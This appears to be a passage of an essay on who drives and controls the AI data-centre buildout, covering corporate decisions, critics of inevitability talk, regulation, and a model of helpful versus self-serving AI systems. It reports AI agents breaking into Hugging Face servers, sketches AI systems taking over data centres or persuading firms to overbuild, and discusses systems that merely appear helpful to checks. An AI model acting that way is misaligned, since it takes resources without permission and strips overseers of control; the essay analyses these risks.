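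A company that builds a data centre chooses the site, the power supply and the contract, even if a rival would otherwise have built it. Executives can use competition as an excuse, and if they are right about the rival, one company's restraint achieves little. AI Now Institute reports that xAI runs 35 gas turbines at its Memphis supercomputer without pollution controls or adequate permits. Competition might explain why xAI hurried, but its managers decided how to generate the power.

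Some critics think talk of AI's own drives has become a way of hiding such decisions. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argues that executives make corporate choices look like a force of nature by describing superintelligence as inevitable. He writes that when they say nobody can stop progress, they mean nobody can stop them. He also objects that private investors will keep the profits if the promised breakthroughs arrive, while the public will bear much of the cost if they don't.

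Schneier and Sanders make a similar charge in their July 2026 article. Political committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a New York congressional primary in which AI safety was an issue. Schneier and Sanders think both companies profit from the idea that their products are so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important problem. They think the greatest risk AI poses to society today is the concentration of wealth and power in companies like these.

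The demand to name decision-makers is sound. Anyone told that "the race requires more compute" should ask who ordered it and on what terms. The claims about motive are weaker. The theory that a company profits from AI's mystique fits both support for regulation and opposition to it, so neither position is much evidence for the theory. A warning can also be correct even if it benefits the person giving it. O'Sullivan calls superintelligence theoretical, and it still is, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face seven months after his essay appeared. That harm came from an AI system acting beyond its authority and from people's decisions about how to test it, so a complete account has to include both.

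The criticism also applies better to talk of competition and inevitability than to claims that AI is directing the buildout. Executives cite competition and inevitability when they defend their spending, but they hardly ever tell investors that an AI system made them spend the money.

### Measures that work on any data centre

Governments can restrict data-centre construction without first settling who or what is driving it. The 2026 pause on grid approvals in Texas, for example, applies whether an executive, a biased planner or a race between rivals led to the project. The AI Now Institute recommends several similar measures, including local restrictions on construction and statewide moratoriums.

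Developers can get around such measures. Companies increasingly install their own generators when the grid cannot supply them, as xAI did in Memphis, and a developer that cannot build in one state may build in another. A pause may also prevent less construction than it seems to, because developers often ask several utilities for power and do not use all of it, so some of the blocked requests would never have become data centres.

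Developers can also overcome local vetoes. Officials in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. According to Schneier and Sanders, the developers sued and forced a settlement that allowed construction. Schneier and Sanders add that local campaigns work best against early, speculative proposals, many of which would probably have failed anyway. They also say the Trump administration has signalled it is willing to override state objections. A rule therefore has to withstand lawsuits and political pressure, whatever the builder's motive.

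Ending tax breaks is a partial exception, because its effect depends partly on a company's motive. AI Now Institute, citing figures from the research group Good Jobs First, reports that Texas lost more than $1 billion in tax revenue to data centres in 2025. The state has used public money to attract data centres while also limiting their access to the grid. Ending the tax breaks would make building there more expensive, which should matter a lot to a company with a doubtful return and much less to one that is afraid of losing a race.

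### Who controls the capacity later?

None of these measures determines what happens inside a data centre once it is running. The people or systems that cause its construction may not be the ones that later decide which jobs run, who has access, and whether the power stays on. That control can change hands without any new construction.

| | People control its use | AI systems control its use |
|---|---|---|
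| **People's aims led to its construction** | A company rents the capacity to customers | Agents take over the servers, or managers gradually stop supervising the software that runs them |
| **An AI system's aims led to its construction** | Managers discover an unnecessary site and rent it out | The system uses the site for its own purposes |

The Hugging Face incident was a brief, small-scale example of the top-right cell of this table. People had built the servers for ordinary business, and the agents used them without permission. *Takeover Not Required* describes a much larger case in the same cell, in which people build the capacity for profit and then hand over more and more of the decisions about it. The fact that human investors paid for today's data centres offers little reassurance to anyone worried about that outcome.

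The bottom-left case is less familiar. If an AI system persuaded a company to build too much, the company's managers could still shut the site, sell it or use it to lower prices for customers. Shareholders would lose money, but people would keep control. An investigation into who directed the construction would help shareholders recover the loss and prevent a repeat, but it would not show whether anyone was still supervising the machines.

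A company could control its budget very well and still have very poor control over its servers, so each kind of control needs its own precautions. Spending limits and independent forecasts help keep construction in line with people's aims. To keep control of the finished capacity, a company needs records of what is running, access that it can revoke, and staff who can cut the power without relying on the system.

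### Do the paths lead to the same place?

For now, the routes differ in how easily people can reverse the buildout. Suppose a company buys the same number of chips every year and each chip lasts five years. If it stops buying, it loses a fifth of its original capacity each year and has only 40% left after three. Investors can start this process without anyone else's agreement by refusing to fund replacements. In a race, each company keeps replacing its chips because its rivals do, so a reversal needs a large shock or a common rule. An AI system that sought compute would have a reason to argue for replacements, and people would have to notice what it was doing before they could stop it.

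Decisions about chips are easier to reverse than decisions about power plants. AI Now Institute reports that states are keeping coal plants open and building gas plants for data centres. These plants can outlast several generations of chips. Long contracts also hold companies to plans that no longer make sense. A town left with a power plant it does not need is in much the same position whether people or AI systems directed the buildout.

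The paths also differ in whose interests the compute serves. Under commercial direction, it mostly serves people who can pay and the companies' owners. The result can be very unequal, as Schneier and Sanders complain, but taxes and public spending can redistribute the gains. Competition may also lower prices for customers while leaving the companies worse off. If an AI system directed the compute toward its own objective, people might benefit by accident, or all of it might go to jobs that nobody asked for. Taxing the system's income would give the public some money but would not change how the compute was used.

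These differences may not last. Butler thought that machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to feed, repair and reproduce them. Lo and Zhao, two researchers at MIT, test this idea with a mathematical model. AI systems in the model either help people, which slows their own growth, or use everything they have to copy themselves. They don't need to plan to reproduce, because whichever kind grows faster becomes more common. Occasionally many systems fail at once, and people may restore some of them.

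A simplified example with 100 helpful systems and 100 self-serving ones shows why restoration matters. In a normal year, the helpful systems double to 200 and the self-serving ones triple to 300. Then a failure hits both groups, and without restoration only one in ten systems survives.

| After the failure | Helpful systems | Self-serving systems |
|---|---|---|
| People restore only the helpful systems | 200 | 30 |
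| People cannot tell them apart and restore them all | 200 | 300 |
| People restore the helpful systems, and nine in ten self-serving systems survive by restoring themselves | 200 | 270 |

Helpfulness wins only in the first row. More generally, Lo and Zhao find that dependence on people favours helpful behaviour if people can recognise and reward it, and if AI systems cannot easily recover without them. Checking whether systems are helpful takes resources, and everyone shares the benefits, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Harsh penalties do not solve the problem, because they can favour systems that merely appear helpful when the checks are imperfect. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, it may be too little for people to survive alongside the systems.

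The model treats AI systems as competing populations, which is a strong simplification because companies choose which systems to keep, and AI systems don't have descendants as animals do. But it identifies conditions under which the paths would converge. If AI systems could maintain and replace their own hardware, people could no longer let an unwanted data centre wear out by refusing to buy new chips. And if people could not tell good advice from bad, they might renew capacity that no longer served them, believing this was an ordinary business decision.

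More capable AI brings both conditions closer on every path. Investors will pay for systems that run data centres with fewer staff because these save money, and competitors will copy them. People still make the chips, connect the power and decide every few years whether to replace the machines. A company that wants to keep control of that decision will need a way to judge it without relying on the AI systems that run on those machines.
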